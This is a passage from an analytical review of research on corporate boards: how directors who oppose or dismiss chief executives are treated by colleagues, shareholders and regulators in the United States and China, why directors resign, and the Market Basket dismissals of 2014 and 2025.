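In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) tested the sociologists' prediction. They studied what they call social distancing, in which directors informally shun a colleague on the board, for instance by not inviting them to meetings or not asking for their advice. Shunning leaves no public record, so they surveyed directors and chief executives at large American companies in the Forbes 500. They combined the answers with records of which directors had taken part in four kinds of governance change that gave boards more control over management.

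Directors who had taken part in these changes experienced more social distancing on their other boards. Colleagues on those boards had no part in any argument over the change, so their behaviour suggests that the directors had gained a bad reputation among managers more widely. Coldness at the company where the change took place would be weaker evidence, because it could be left over from the argument.

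The effect was strongest for directors with low or medium status in the corporate elite. High-status directors suffered less for taking part, perhaps because others still wanted their contacts and good opinion.

Directors who had recently experienced social distancing, even only indirectly, were less likely to take part in such changes afterwards. If seeing a colleague shunned makes a director cautious, the elite can discipline many directors by punishing a few.

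Other explanations are possible. People who push for governance changes may be more abrasive than most, and colleagues might have avoided them anyway. Abrasiveness would not easily explain why they became less active after being shunned, though they might have had fewer opportunities. The answers also depend on how directors interpreted their colleagues' behaviour, and those who expect hostility may notice more of it.

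Evidence about governance changes is only a rough guide to dismissals. Managers elsewhere might resent a dismissal more than other governance changes because it ends the career of someone they know, or less because they also think that person had failed. Chu and Davis showed that the American elite has also become less tightly connected since the survey, so news of a director's behaviour may now reach fewer of the people who would punish it.

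### Who votes against management in China

Chinese companies name each dissenting independent director in their disclosures, so researchers can study individual votes. In annual reports for 2004 to 2012, Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour.

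Simply comparing directors who dissent with those who do not would be misleading, because managers and large shareholders decide what the board votes on. A chief executive who expects resistance may drop a questionable deal before the meeting, leaving vigilant directors with nothing to oppose and a voting record that looks compliant.

Jiang and colleagues therefore compared directors who voted on the same proposal. These directors faced the same company, results and proposal, so none of those can explain why one objected and another did not. This method only works where the independent directors disagreed, which left 721 proposals. On these, the average chance that a director dissented was 34.1%. The table shows how this chance changed with a director's circumstances.

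| Circumstance | Change in the chance of dissent |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | 2.8 points lower |
| In the first term, not the second | About 5 points lower |
| More press mentions (by one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| More board seats (by one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

The best evidence that directors consider their careers when they vote is that independent directors in China dissent more in their second term than in their first. They are limited to two three-year terms, so they need the goodwill of management or a large shareholder to be reappointed after the first but have no reappointment to lose in the second. Industry experience did not explain the difference. Dissent similarly rises when the chair who appointed a director leaves.

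Age mattered only for directors who already had a reputation. Among those the main newspapers had mentioned, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent from 45.6% to about 23%. A well-known director in mid-career has a reputation to protect and many years left to benefit from it.

Chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely to dissent, and lawyers the most likely. Ma and Khanna had found no significant difference for lawyers. But according to Jiang and colleagues, the earlier study used independent directors' joint opinions, which cannot show how individuals differ.

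Few of these votes can have been about dismissing a chief executive. Only 13.7% of the contested proposals, about 118 in nine years, concerned choosing, appointing or replacing directors and executives, and chief executive dismissals can be only some of those. The study is therefore better evidence about who is willing to oppose management publicly than about who would vote to remove a chief executive.

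### What dissenters gained and lost

Dissent rarely changed the board's decision, and 92% of the contested proposals passed. But companies reappointed 44.6% of the dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the directors who had not dissented. Another 10.7% of the dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the others.

The dissenters who left might have wanted to give up board work anyway. To check this, Jiang and colleagues looked at dissenters who also had seats at other companies. Over the same period, these directors lost an average of 0.40 seats elsewhere, compared with 0.42 for colleagues who had not dissented. The extra departures therefore seem to be connected with the board where the dispute took place, although some directors may have chosen to leave it.

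Within three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more new seats on other companies' boards than colleagues from the same board who had not dissented. This supports Fama and Jensen, but the reward is small. A first-term director who dissents gives up about an 11% chance of another term. If the early departures come on top of that, the expected loss is about 0.15 of a seat, which cancels out the gain. This comparison is rough because the reappointment figures do not adjust for differences between boards.

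The gain in seats and the risk of losing the current seat were both significant only for less well-known directors. A company learns more from one public objection by a director it knows little about than from one by a director with a long record. Well-known directors risk less by dissenting but also gain fewer seats, so they may dissent to protect their reputations.

Other Chinese research gives less reason to think that vigilance helps a director's career. Ma and Khanna, and separately Du, He and Rui, found that open disagreement made directors more likely to lose their current seat. These results are compatible with gains at other companies. A company tends not to reward a director for opposing its management, so the director has to hope that other companies will notice and approve.

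### Fear of the regulator

Dissent can also protect a director from punishment. Chinese company law holds directors responsible for the consequences of a decision unless there is evidence that they dissented. When the securities regulator or a stock exchange finds wrongdoing, it can sanction the executives responsible and can also sanction independent directors for negligence.

Jiang and colleagues found that 43.9% of independent directors at companies the authorities had sanctioned received a penalty themselves. Dissenting on a related proposal reduced that chance to about 31%, although the result was significant only at the 10% level.

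Dissenters did not fare significantly better than silent colleagues on the same board. Jiang and colleagues think regulators are more lenient towards all the independent directors if at least one objected. If so, one director's objection can protect the others, which gives each director a reason to wait for someone else to speak.

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring*, asked whether directors become more vigilant after an acquaintance is punished, using data on 3,728 Chinese companies from 2004 to 2019. They identified directors who had served on a board with someone the regulator later fined or banned from the market over events at a different company. They excluded anyone connected with the company where the offence took place, and ignored votes in which a previously penalised director took part. This left 988 directors who were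 connected to a penalised person but had no direct experience of a penalty.

These directors faced the same legal risk as everyone else in a given year, but one of their acquaintances had now been penalized. Their likelihood of voting against management then roughly doubled relative to that of directors with no such connection. The two groups had voted similarly before the penalty, and the difference lasted several years. It was larger when the director and the penalized acquaintance had the same gender or a similar professional background, and at companies more likely to attract a penalty.

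Dissent remained very rare. In the whole sample, independent directors cast 3,494 dissenting votes out of 2.8 million, or about one in 800, so doubling that rate would bring it to about one in 400. Directors may also have raised more objections in private, which the records would not show.

A fear of punishment for staying silent changes the calculation of the director who speaks first. Suppose again that a successful attempt is worth b to that director, a failed one costs c, and the chance of success is p. Silence now has an expected cost as well, equal to the chance of a penalty (q) multiplied by its size (s). If dissent gives complete protection, speaking is the better choice when

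p > (c − q × s) ÷ (b + c)

With b at 1, c at 3 and no penalties, the director needs a 75% chance of success to act. If the director thinks there is a 5% chance of a penalty of 10, the threshold falls to 62.5%. If an acquaintance's punishment raises that estimate to 10%, the threshold falls to 50%. The director may then be willing to act without having learned anything new about colleagues or the chief executive.

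The average fine was about $24,000, roughly twice what an independent directorship paid in 2019, although this includes fines on executives. Penalised independent directors also later held fewer board seats and earned less from each.

The change in votes may reflect fear or greater suspicion of managers. A director who sees an acquaintance punished may conclude, without becoming more afraid, that managers mislead boards more often than the director had thought. The stronger reaction at riskier companies fits both explanations. In either case, directors seem to respond to penalties they hear about from people they know, even though all the penalties are public.

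### Lost votes at other companies

The American study *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2023) looked at outside directors who sat on a board that forced out its chief executive and who also had seats on other boards. It examined how shareholders at the other companies voted when these directors next stood for re-election.

Shareholders can show disapproval of a director by withholding their votes or voting against the director. When a director serves on two boards and one dismisses its chief executive, the dismissal gives shareholders at the other company no reason to blame the director for their own company's results. If they withhold more votes afterward, the dismissal has probably changed their opinion of the director. Unlike a count of board seats, shareholder votes do not depend on which seats the director wanted to keep.

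Von Meyerinck and colleagues studied S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2017. They used a stricter version of Parrino's rule and did not count a departure as forced if the chief executive stayed at the company for more than a month afterwards. They identified 206 dismissals, and compared 607 re-elections of directors who had served on the boards that made them with nearly 88,000 other re-elections.

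After a dismissal, the share of withheld votes rose by 1.2 percentage points more for these directors than for others. The average director had 6.1% of votes withheld, so this is an increase of about a fifth. It was larger than the increase for directors connected with a company that corrected its accounts (0.5 points) or faced a shareholder lawsuit (0.9 points), and half the increase for those connected with a bankruptcy (2.4 points). Shareholder support showed no sign of recovering over the next three re-elections.

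A one-percentage-point rise in withheld votes does not cost a director their seat, but dismissals also increased by about 4 percentage points the chance that a director would have at least 15% of votes withheld. Von Meyerinck and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala, which found that even modest increases in withheld votes lead to more departures, more demotions from board committees and fewer opportunities elsewhere.

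Shareholders might have been reacting to the poor results that led to the dismissal. Von Meyerinck and colleagues therefore matched each company with one that seemed equally likely to dismiss its chief executive but did not. Shareholders still withheld about one percentage point more of their votes from directors from the companies that dismissed their chief executives. The gap changed little after accounting for how negative the press coverage had been.

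The directors did not seem to be neglecting their other boards either. They attended as many meetings as before, and the sudden death of a chief executive, which also creates a lot of work, had no effect on votes. Directors who joined the first company just after a dismissal did not lose support.

### When a dismissal damages reputation

Shareholders punished directors for only some dismissals. Von Meyerinck and colleagues found a significant loss of votes when the company had been doing badly before the dismissal, but not when it hadn't. The loss was also significant when the chief executive had served between three and 13 years, but not earlier or later. It was about twice as large when the board had no permanent successor to announce. It was also about twice as large for co-opted directors as for others, and significant only for those who were co-opted. Members of the pay or nomination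 committees lost votes, while other directors did not.

Von Meyerinck and colleagues conclude that shareholders punish directors for supervising the chief executive badly, and that a late or unprepared dismissal is evidence of bad supervision. They found less evidence that shareholders blame directors for choosing the wrong person. Directors who had helped hire the chief executive but left before the dismissal lost no significant support.

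This could also explain why share prices usually rise when a company announces a dismissal. Investors may welcome the chief executive's departure but think less of the directors for taking so long to act.

In a summary of the published article, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2025) give the example of Pat Gelsinger, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel. The board lost patience with slow progress in regaining market share and told him to retire or be removed. It then appointed two interim leaders because it had no permanent successor ready. The timing and lack of preparation fit the type of dismissal that damages directors' reputations.

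The exceptions are less certain than the main result because some depend on very few cases. About 88% of the 206 dismissals followed poor performance, which leaves roughly 25 that did not. Only about four took place after the chief executive had served more than 13 years. With so few cases, a real loss of votes could easily go undetected, so it would be risky for directors to assume that an early dismissal is safe.

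Von Meyerinck and colleagues found no type of dismissal after which directors gained votes, so the best a director could expect from shareholders at other companies was no reaction. This lowers the value of success in the first speaker's calculation. If a damaged reputation reduces b from 1 to 0.5 and c remains 3, the required chance of success rises from 75% to 86%.

The effect could make a slow board even slower to dismiss a bad chief executive. Directors who have let one stay for years will reveal their own failure if they act. Directors at the matched companies, which kept their chief executives, did not suffer the same loss. Co-opted directors would have the most to lose by admitting the mistake. Shareholders who want quicker dismissals may therefore be discouraging them by blaming directors, although the prospect of blame could also lead directors to supervise more closely from the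 start.

### Board seats after a dismissal

Studies that count board seats have more mixed results. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2021), in an earlier version of their article, describe the main ones. Farrell and Whidbee found in 2000 that outside directors were more likely to leave a company after it dismissed its chief executive, but that those who stayed were more likely to gain seats elsewhere. Marcel, Cowen and Ballinger found in 2017 that more directors left after disruptive successions in which the board appointed an interim chief executive. Ellis, Guo and Mobbs found no reward in additional seats, but they found that directors with experience of a dismissal were more likely to dismiss the chief executive of another struggling company, which suggests that they had learned from it.

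The difference between directors who stayed and those who left could reflect their part in the dismissal. A board might keep the directors who led the dismissal and replace the chief executive's allies, and other companies might then want to recruit the directors who led it. The difference could also reflect ability, since able directors are more likely to keep their seats and receive new offers whatever happens to the chief executive. A director may also leave because the work is finished or to protect their reputation.

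Von Meyerinck and colleagues followed directors involved in dismissing a chief executive for five years and compared them with directors at a second company where they also held a board seat. Within a year of the dismissal, the directors involved were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have lost a seat, against an average chance of 13.1%. Nearly all of the increase came from seats lost at the company that had dismissed its chief executive. Over five years they were also 8.7 percentage points more likely to gain a new seat, so the number of seats they held recovered, but the new ones tended to be at smaller companies, which usually offer less pay and prestige.

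They also report that these directors were 12.1 points more likely to have left the market for directors after one year. This is hard to reconcile with the 7.6-point increase in the chance of losing any seat, because a director who leaves the market must lose every seat. The drop in company size is a more plausible sign of career damage, but it could partly reflect choice, since some directors may prefer a smaller, quieter company after a difficult dismissal.

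### Who is judging the director

Much of the disagreement makes sense if directors are judged by several groups with different interests and information. Fellow directors know who spoke first and who resisted, and many are managers who might one day be opposed or removed themselves. Shareholders want good results but usually see only the outcome. A regulator wants to know whether a director tried to prevent wrongdoing, which a recorded objection can prove.

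Differences in who sits on boards may explain why dissent brought directors new seats in China while similar behaviour brought shunning in the United States. According to Jiang and colleagues, executives of other companies made up about half of independent directors in America but only 14% in their Chinese sample, where academics and former officials were more common. Chinese directors therefore depended less on the goodwill of chief executives. Chief executives who sat on other companies' boards were among the least likely to vote against management, which suggests that they sympathised with it.

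The effect on a director's career also depends on whether the director wants to keep a seat or find a new one. Jiang and colleagues cite Kaplan and Reishus's 1990 argument that boards retain directors largely out of loyalty but choose new ones largely for their reputation. This fits the Chinese dissenters, who lost support on their own boards but gained it elsewhere.

American shareholders find it harder to judge individual directors because companies do not publish directors' votes. Von Meyerinck and colleagues count every outside director on the board at the time as involved in the dismissal, including any who voted against it. Shareholders can see which committees a director sat on and whether the director joined under the dismissed chief executive, and both affected their votes. They also have to know about the director's other seat, and the loss of support was 60% to 74% larger where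 the same institutional investors held above-average stakes in both companies.

Directors may still hope to please the shareholders who elect them. A 2018 study by Fos, Li and Tsoutsoura, which von Meyerinck and colleagues cite, found that chief executive turnover depends more on performance when directors are close to re-election. Shareholders of a struggling company may want a dismissal and reward it with their votes, while investors in other companies see it as a sign of poor supervision.

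The audience explanation is a plausible way to reconcile the results, but none of these studies established it. The studies also differ in what they examined. Westphal and Khanna studied governance changes, Jiang and colleagues studied open dissent, and von Meyerinck and colleagues studied completed dismissals. The research also spans two countries and different periods. A better test would follow the same directors after one dismissal and record how colleagues, investors and regulators each treated them.

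If outside shareholders see only the board's decision and not how each director voted, a director's incentives change as support for a dismissal grows. The first director to speak against the chief executive mainly risks their standing with fellow directors, who will remember it if the attempt fails. Once a majority has formed, an undecided director who votes to keep the chief executive will still face shareholders' reaction to the dismissal, and may also annoy the colleagues who are about to win. A director could therefore join the majority at the last moment for career reasons, without having changed their opinion of the chief executive.

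## Directors who resign instead of voting against the chief executive

A director who wants the chief executive gone but expects to lose the vote can leave the board instead. As Eckstein and Granov explain in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024), directors of Delaware companies can resign at any time, and the other directors cannot refuse the resignation.

How a resignation affects a dismissal vote depends on which side the director was on. When a supporter of the chief executive resigns, the chief executive loses a vote but the critics do not gain one, so the margin shifts by half as much as it would if the supporter had voted for dismissal. A critic's resignation helps the chief executive because the critics lose a vote.

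### When leaving costs less than opposing

A director who resigns gives up the pay, contacts and prestige of the seat, but avoids a fight with colleagues and any blame for what the company does next. Resignation adds a third option to the first speaker's calculation. As before, a successful attempt is worth 1 to that director, a failed one is worth −3, and a director who stays silent may incur a penalty of 10. Suppose the seat is worth 1, and both dissent and resignation fully protect the director from the penalty.

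| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a penalty for silence | Value of speaking | Value of silence | Value of resigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | −1.4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 40% | 15% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 60% | 15% | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1 |

The director does best to stay silent in the first case, resign in the second and speak in the third. A greater fear of punishment makes silence less attractive, but whether the director then speaks or resigns depends on how much support they expect. Directors who underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts may therefore resign from boards where they could have won.

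Resigning does not always protect a director from shareholder lawsuits. In a 2013 case about Puda Coal, shareholders alleged that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets. Three independent directors knew about this but resigned without suing to recover the assets, which left the chairman as the only director. A Delaware judge let the shareholders' claim against the three go ahead. Another judge did the same that year in a case about the company Fuqi, where some directors had resigned in open protest and others quietly.

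Neither judge decided whether the directors were liable or set out when a resignation becomes a breach of duty. Eckstein and Granov argue that this uncertainty discourages directors from resigning in protest. It could also lead some critics to stay on the board and oppose the chief executive, because they might be sued for leaving.

### Disputes that end in a resignation

The main American evidence on open disputes comes from *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017). Gerdes's University of Alabama article on an early draft, also titled *Boardroom Brawls*, reports that Agrawal and Chen found about 1,100 resignation letters from 1994 to 2006 and traced 181 of the resignations to a dispute. The disputes were about corporate strategy, financial policy, how the board worked, and managers who put their own interests ahead of shareholders'.

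Share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public. The fall was larger when the departing director was an insider, and particularly large when the dispute was about strategy, financing or managers' self-interest. The companies performed poorly for up to a year before and after the dispute, and were more likely than others to be delisted in the following year.

The price may have fallen because investors were reacting to what the dispute revealed, rather than because the resignation itself harmed the company. That would also explain why they reacted more strongly when insiders resigned, since insiders usually know more about the business.

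Recently appointed directors, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers were more likely to be involved in a dispute. The finding on recent appointees fits poorly with research on co-option, though some of these appointees may have represented investors.

These cases are not typical of all boardroom disputes. The 181 resignations came from only 80 companies, all of them small (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*). Until August 2004, a company had to disclose a disagreement only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. For most of the period, the data therefore cover only directors who wanted outsiders to know about the disagreement.

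In Dewally and Peck's *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, directors who publicly announced their resignations were in their mid-fifties and still working, while those who left quietly were mostly in their mid-sixties and retiring from professional life. In China, too, well-known directors in mid-career were more willing to dissent than older ones.

### Leaving before bad news

Most directors who leave give no sign of a dispute. Fahlenbrach and colleagues asked whether these quiet departures are also a sign of trouble. They followed independent directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 and counted 7,154 departures, or about 7.5% of directors a year.

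Many of these departures were easy to explain. Directors were about three times as likely to leave once they reached 70, and more likely to leave if they had recently joined another board or had missed too many meetings. Departures were also more common after bad results or a change of chief executive during the previous year. Fahlenbrach and colleagues used these patterns to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, and called a departure a surprise if that chance was above 75%. About 30% of departures were surprises.

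Companies were more likely to run into trouble in the 12 months after a surprise departure.

| Event | Average yearly rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| A month with an extreme fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

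Shares in these companies also returned about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month less than shares in companies that had lost no independent director, after adjusting for other characteristics that affect returns. This pattern did not appear after expected departures. Similarly, CEIBS's *Jumping off the Sinking Ship* describes research from China that found company performance fell after independent directors left early, but not after they completed their full six years.

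Either the directors foresaw trouble, or their departure caused it by weakening the board. To find out which, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 124 independent directors who died in office, since a death also creates an unexpected vacancy but has nothing to do with the company's prospects. Performance did not worsen after these deaths, and bad events did not become more common. The researchers concluded that directors leave because they expect trouble.

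The comparison is weaker evidence about what happens when a critic resigns. Directors die regardless of their opinions, but a resignation over the chief executive's performance may remove the director most likely to challenge the chief executive. Boards could therefore cope well with deaths and still suffer from losing their critics. A moderate effect would also be hard to detect with only 124 deaths.

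The study does not show whether the departing directors opposed the chief executive, had supported them until then or wanted to protect their own reputations. Surprise departures are also not a reliable warning, since the figures in the table suggest that nearly four in five were not followed by any of the listed events within a year.

Even so, directors who foresee trouble are useful to a board that is deciding whether to replace its chief executive. If they leave early, the board loses their information as well as their votes. Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggest paying directors in a way that makes it more expensive to quit before bad news. This could keep knowledgeable critics on the board, but it might also make them more anxious to avoid a fight in which they could lose their seats.

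### What companies disclose about a resignation

American companies must report a director's resignation to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. They do not usually have to give a reason. But if the director resigned because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must briefly describe the disagreement. The director can reply in a letter, which the company must also publish.

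A company can try to avoid this by calling the dispute a personal quarrel. In May 2006, Hewlett-Packard's directors voted by secret ballot to ask a colleague to resign for leaking information to the press. Another director, Thomas Perkins, objected strongly to how the chairman had handled the matter, resigned and walked out. The company reported his resignation without mentioning a disagreement, reasoning that Perkins had disagreed only with the chairman.

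The SEC rejected that argument in *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007). It ruled that the dispute was about company policy and governance, so Hewlett-Packard should have disclosed it. The same reasoning would probably cover a director who resigned over a board's refusal to dismiss its chief executive.

Under SEC staff guidance reproduced by PwC, a company does not have to file this report if it decides not to nominate a director for another term. A board can therefore drop a critic at the next election without a special announcement or an explanation.

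Companies almost never report that a director resigned over a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov examined filings from 2016 to 2024 by the companies then in the S&P 500 and found 3,825 resignations, of which the companies attributed four, or about 0.1%, to a disagreement. The true rate is slightly higher, because the four were incidents involving 12 directors in total, and the 3,825 include resignations by senior executives, to whom the disagreement rule does not apply in the same way. An earlier study found a rate of 1.6% for 2004 to 2012.

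Ten of the 12 directors left in two groups, after disputes at least partly about who should manage the company. Six resigned from the energy company Williams after failing to remove its chief executive, and four left the laboratory equipment maker Bio-Rad over "executive personnel and corporate governance matters". Directors who leave together may find it easier to speak openly because none has to take all the blame. But group departures are also harder for a company to attribute to other causes, so a lone critic's resignation may be more likely to go unreported.

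Peter Thiel's departure from Meta's board in 2022 may be an example. Meta's filing cited no disagreement, but according to press reports described by Eckstein and Granov, Thiel had objected to the company's focus on the metaverse at the board meeting before he left.

Directors may also keep quiet to spare their former colleagues, avoid questions about their own part in the problem or find another seat. Marshall, cited by Eckstein and Granov, found that directors who resigned in protest lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Chinese directors who dissented without resigning gained seats elsewhere. Resigning publicly may therefore hurt a critic's career more than voting against management, although the two results come from different countries and methods.

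In *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested how candidly independent directors explain their resignations. Directors were more likely to resign if they had stronger reputations or if the company was about to perform badly. Those who resigned often gave harmless reasons that were impossible to check. Investors seemed to doubt these reasons, because share prices fell on the news, but the prices did not fall far enough to reflect the weak results that followed.

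A director who resigns citing "personal reasons" may be telling the truth, but the explanation is poor evidence that the director was content with the chief executive. Researchers will miss most of the directors who left over a dispute if they count only disclosed disagreements. They could count every early departure instead, but that would include many directors who left because they were ill, busy or bored.

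### When China raised directors' penalties

China's New Securities Law, which took effect in March 2020, increased the penalties for directors of companies that publish false accounts. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, put the increase at 17-fold and used it to study why independent directors resign. A seat is worth keeping only if its value exceeds the expected penalty. If the penalty rises 17-fold and the seat's value stays the same, the highest chance of being penalized that a director can accept falls to a seventeenth of what it was. A director who would have accepted a 34% chance before the law would accept only 2% after it.

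Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* summarises the later results of this research. Resignations became more frequent after the law, especially at companies where false accounts were already more likely and among directors with more reputation to lose. Share prices fell when directors resigned, and fell further at the riskier companies.

Directors often voted against proposals about financial reporting before they resigned, so resigning was not always a way to avoid voting against a proposal. Some seem to have left after their objections failed, though companies may also have pressed dissenters to go. For an outsider, a recorded objection followed by a resignation is a stronger warning than either alone.

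Chinese directors also dissented more after an acquaintance was punished, so fear of a penalty can apparently lead directors to dissent, resign, or do one and then the other. They may prefer to dissent when they think it will protect them or change the decision, and to resign when they expect neither.

A large court award in November 2021 against the drug company Kangmei, which had overstated its cash by $4.3 billion, led more independent directors to resign. Fortune (2021) reported that most companies cited personal reasons for the resignations. Some companies were left with boards on which fewer than the required one-third of directors were independent.

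The law's heavier penalties were meant to make boards more vigilant, but they also drove away some of the directors who took the risk of false accounts most seriously. According to Yang, their replacements had characteristics associated with weaker monitoring of managers. People with valuable reputations may have been less willing to accept the risk, leaving companies to choose from those with less to lose. The number of companies buying liability insurance for their directors tripled, and two years after the law passed, new rules exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances.

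### How one resignation changes the vote

Suppose a board of nine is split 5–4 in favour of the chief executive, who is one of the five. The critics need one of the other four supporters to change sides. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the critics have a 59% chance of gaining a majority.

One critic now resigns, and the split becomes 5–3. The remaining critics need two supporters to change sides, because one would only produce a 4–4 tie and the motion would fail. Their chance of success falls to 18%.

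The remaining directors can usually fill the vacancy, and the chief executive's side has the majority. If it appoints a firm ally, the split becomes 6–3. The critics still need two of the original four supporters, so their chance remains 18%. The appointment matters because another critic in that seat would have restored the 5–4 split and the 59% chance.

The three remaining critics may also take the first resignation as a sign that they cannot win. If a second critic resigns and another firm ally takes the seat, the split is 7–2. The last two critics then need three of the original four supporters to change sides, and their chance of success is about 3%.

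## Dismissals that are fought or reversed after the vote

Critics who win the vote may still fail to remove the chief executive. The body that appoints the directors can replace those who voted for the dismissal, and employees, customers or suppliers can stop the company from operating until the board gives in. Directors of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, dismissed the same chief executive in 2014 and 2025, and he got his job back only the first time.

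### The 2014 revolt at Market Basket

Arthur T. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008. Laster (2026), the Delaware judge who ruled on his second dismissal in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, described him as an excellent operator who saw little need for a board. In 2012, Demoulas told the directors that there was "only one boss in the company".

Two branches of the family shared control. Each appointed two of the seven directors, and together they chose the other three. Then a relative who had usually supported Demoulas sided with his cousins, which gave them a majority of the shares. The cousins replaced two directors, so the board's majority shifted without any director having to change sides. The new majority dismissed Demoulas for refusing to give the board information or meet its members. Laster dates both the relative's switch and the dismissal to June 2014.

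Employees walked out, customers boycotted the chain and many suppliers refused to fill its orders. Eventually all the stores closed. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In July, Demoulas proposed that he and his three sisters buy their cousins' shares. The two sides agreed in August on a price of $1.6 billion, which the buyers financed with debt. The purchase allowed Demoulas to return as chief executive under a new board, without persuading the directors who had voted to dismiss him.

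Demoulas denied any part in the walkout. Laster did not believe him, partly because Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him.

### How his sisters built a new majority

After the buyout, each sister owned 20.4% of the company, Demoulas owned 28.4%, and a trust for the next generation held the rest. The sisters had supported his return but came to feel that he excluded them from the business. Between 2019 and 2023 they elected three outside directors to the five-member board, one at a time: the investor Steven Collins, the corporate lawyer Jay Hachigian and the property executive Michael Keyes. Demoulas opposed the first two and refused to meet either before they joined.

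All three directors count as co-opted, so Coles and colleagues' measures would have suggested a friendly board, but these directors later dismissed him.

The three had a majority from October 2023 but did not use it against Demoulas for more than a year and a half. In April 2024 they and the other directors unanimously approved a bonus and a raise for him, and he concluded that his job was safe. As in the Israeli board minutes, the unanimous vote hid serious doubts. After the meeting, Collins wrote a private report card that gave Demoulas an A for running the business and a D for his dealings with the family, including communication and succession.

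The ruling also describes in unusual detail how Bill Shea, Demoulas's closest friend on the board, wavered. In August 2024 Shea met Hachigian, one of the sisters, and her lawyer to agree on changes that Demoulas should make, and promised at least three times to support them. Laster found that Shea then warned Demoulas. Two weeks after the meeting, Shea voted against giving Demoulas the written list of changes. The following March, according to Hachigian, Shea agreed in private that it made sense to step down as chair. But he did not step down at the board meeting that followed, and he abstained when the other directors replaced him.

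Shea may have acted out of friendship, under pressure from Demoulas or because he disagreed with parts of the plan. Whatever his reason, his private assurances did not reliably predict his votes, and asking for his support gave Demoulas advance notice.

Demoulas also tried to count the votes himself, asking each director in January 2025 whether they would fire him despite the company's strong results. Hachigian and Collins said they might, depending on the circumstances, and Keyes said he didn't know. The three took the question as a threat or a dare and left the meeting doubting that they could work with him.

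### The second dismissal

In April 2025, Hachigian and Collins heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. The outside directors also learned that he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses without asking the board, to thank them for their support in 2014. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, then formed an executive committee that left out Shea because they expected him to pass information to Demoulas. In late May the committee suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law.

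His supporters set up a website that published contact details for the directors and the sisters, who received death threats. A newspaper article called for a boycott, and two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to win employees over. Other executives kept the business going. The sisters removed Shea in August. In September, after mediation failed, the three remaining directors voted unanimously to dismiss Demoulas and made the chief financial officer interim chief executive.

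By then, an investigation by a law firm had concluded that Demoulas had condoned, and probably organised, plans for another walkout. But the firm was also advising the three directors, so it was not neutral about their decision.

The directors asked a Delaware court to confirm the dismissal. By the trial, nobody disputed that the votes were legally valid, but Demoulas argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to help his sisters. In April 2026 Laster ruled against him. He applied the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted in good faith and asks only whether their decision was rational. To overcome that presumption, Demoulas had to show that at least two of the three directors were careless, acted in bad faith or were not independent. Laster accepted that Demoulas ran the business well, but held that directors can also consider how a chief executive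 treats the board and the owners.

Parts of the ruling make it easier for directors to act before a chief executive can organise resistance. Directors do not have to wait for harm if the risk is credible, according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, and a chief executive who is also a director has no special right to advance notice. The law firm Akin Gump adds that directors can form a committee that excludes a colleague if they have a rational basis for thinking the colleague may leak information.

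### What differed the second time

The most important difference was probably that the owners did not give way in 2025. The sisters together owned 61% of the shares and kept them, whereas the cousins in 2014 were willing to sell and owed their majority to one relative's recent change of sides.

The sisters' majority was less secure than it looks, because they did not always agree and one of them, Glorianne, had tried hard to avoid a confrontation. Demoulas and one sister would have had 48.8% of the votes, or about 59% if the trust had also voted with them, enough to replace the whole board. One relative could therefore have shifted control again, as in 2014.

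Another buyout would also have been difficult. When Hachigian considered the sale of one family's stake in 2024, he doubted that any institution would invest $1.2 billion while the company was governed as it was.

The directors were also better prepared. Before the suspension, Hachigian had asked a close friend of one of the sisters to consider serving as interim chief executive. The directors then suspended Demoulas together with the people they thought most able to organise a walkout.

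It is less clear that this preparation prevented a second shutdown. Hachigian admitted that he had not checked the reports of a planned walkout, and a recently retired executive had told him earlier that he doubted one would happen. Employees may also have felt less strongly about Demoulas after eleven years. Laster reports that the company has performed well since the dismissal, but the trial record covers only the first few months.

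### Shareholders as a source of power

The sisters' role fits the broader argument of *Embattled CEOs* (Kahan and Rock, 2008) that American chief executives have been losing power since about 2000, to their boards and perhaps even more to their shareholders. The paper starts from the 1960s, when one executive told Mace that directors who didn't go along with the president "tend to find themselves asked to leave".

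Kahan and Rock distinguish three aspects of a chief executive's power:

- how far they can make decisions alone or with only formal approval
- how easily others can challenge or punish those decisions afterwards
- the range of decisions they control, including how large the company is.

They attribute the decline to lasting changes, such as more independent boards and the growth of institutional investors and activist hedge funds. Their argument is about listed companies, so it applies to Market Basket only by analogy.

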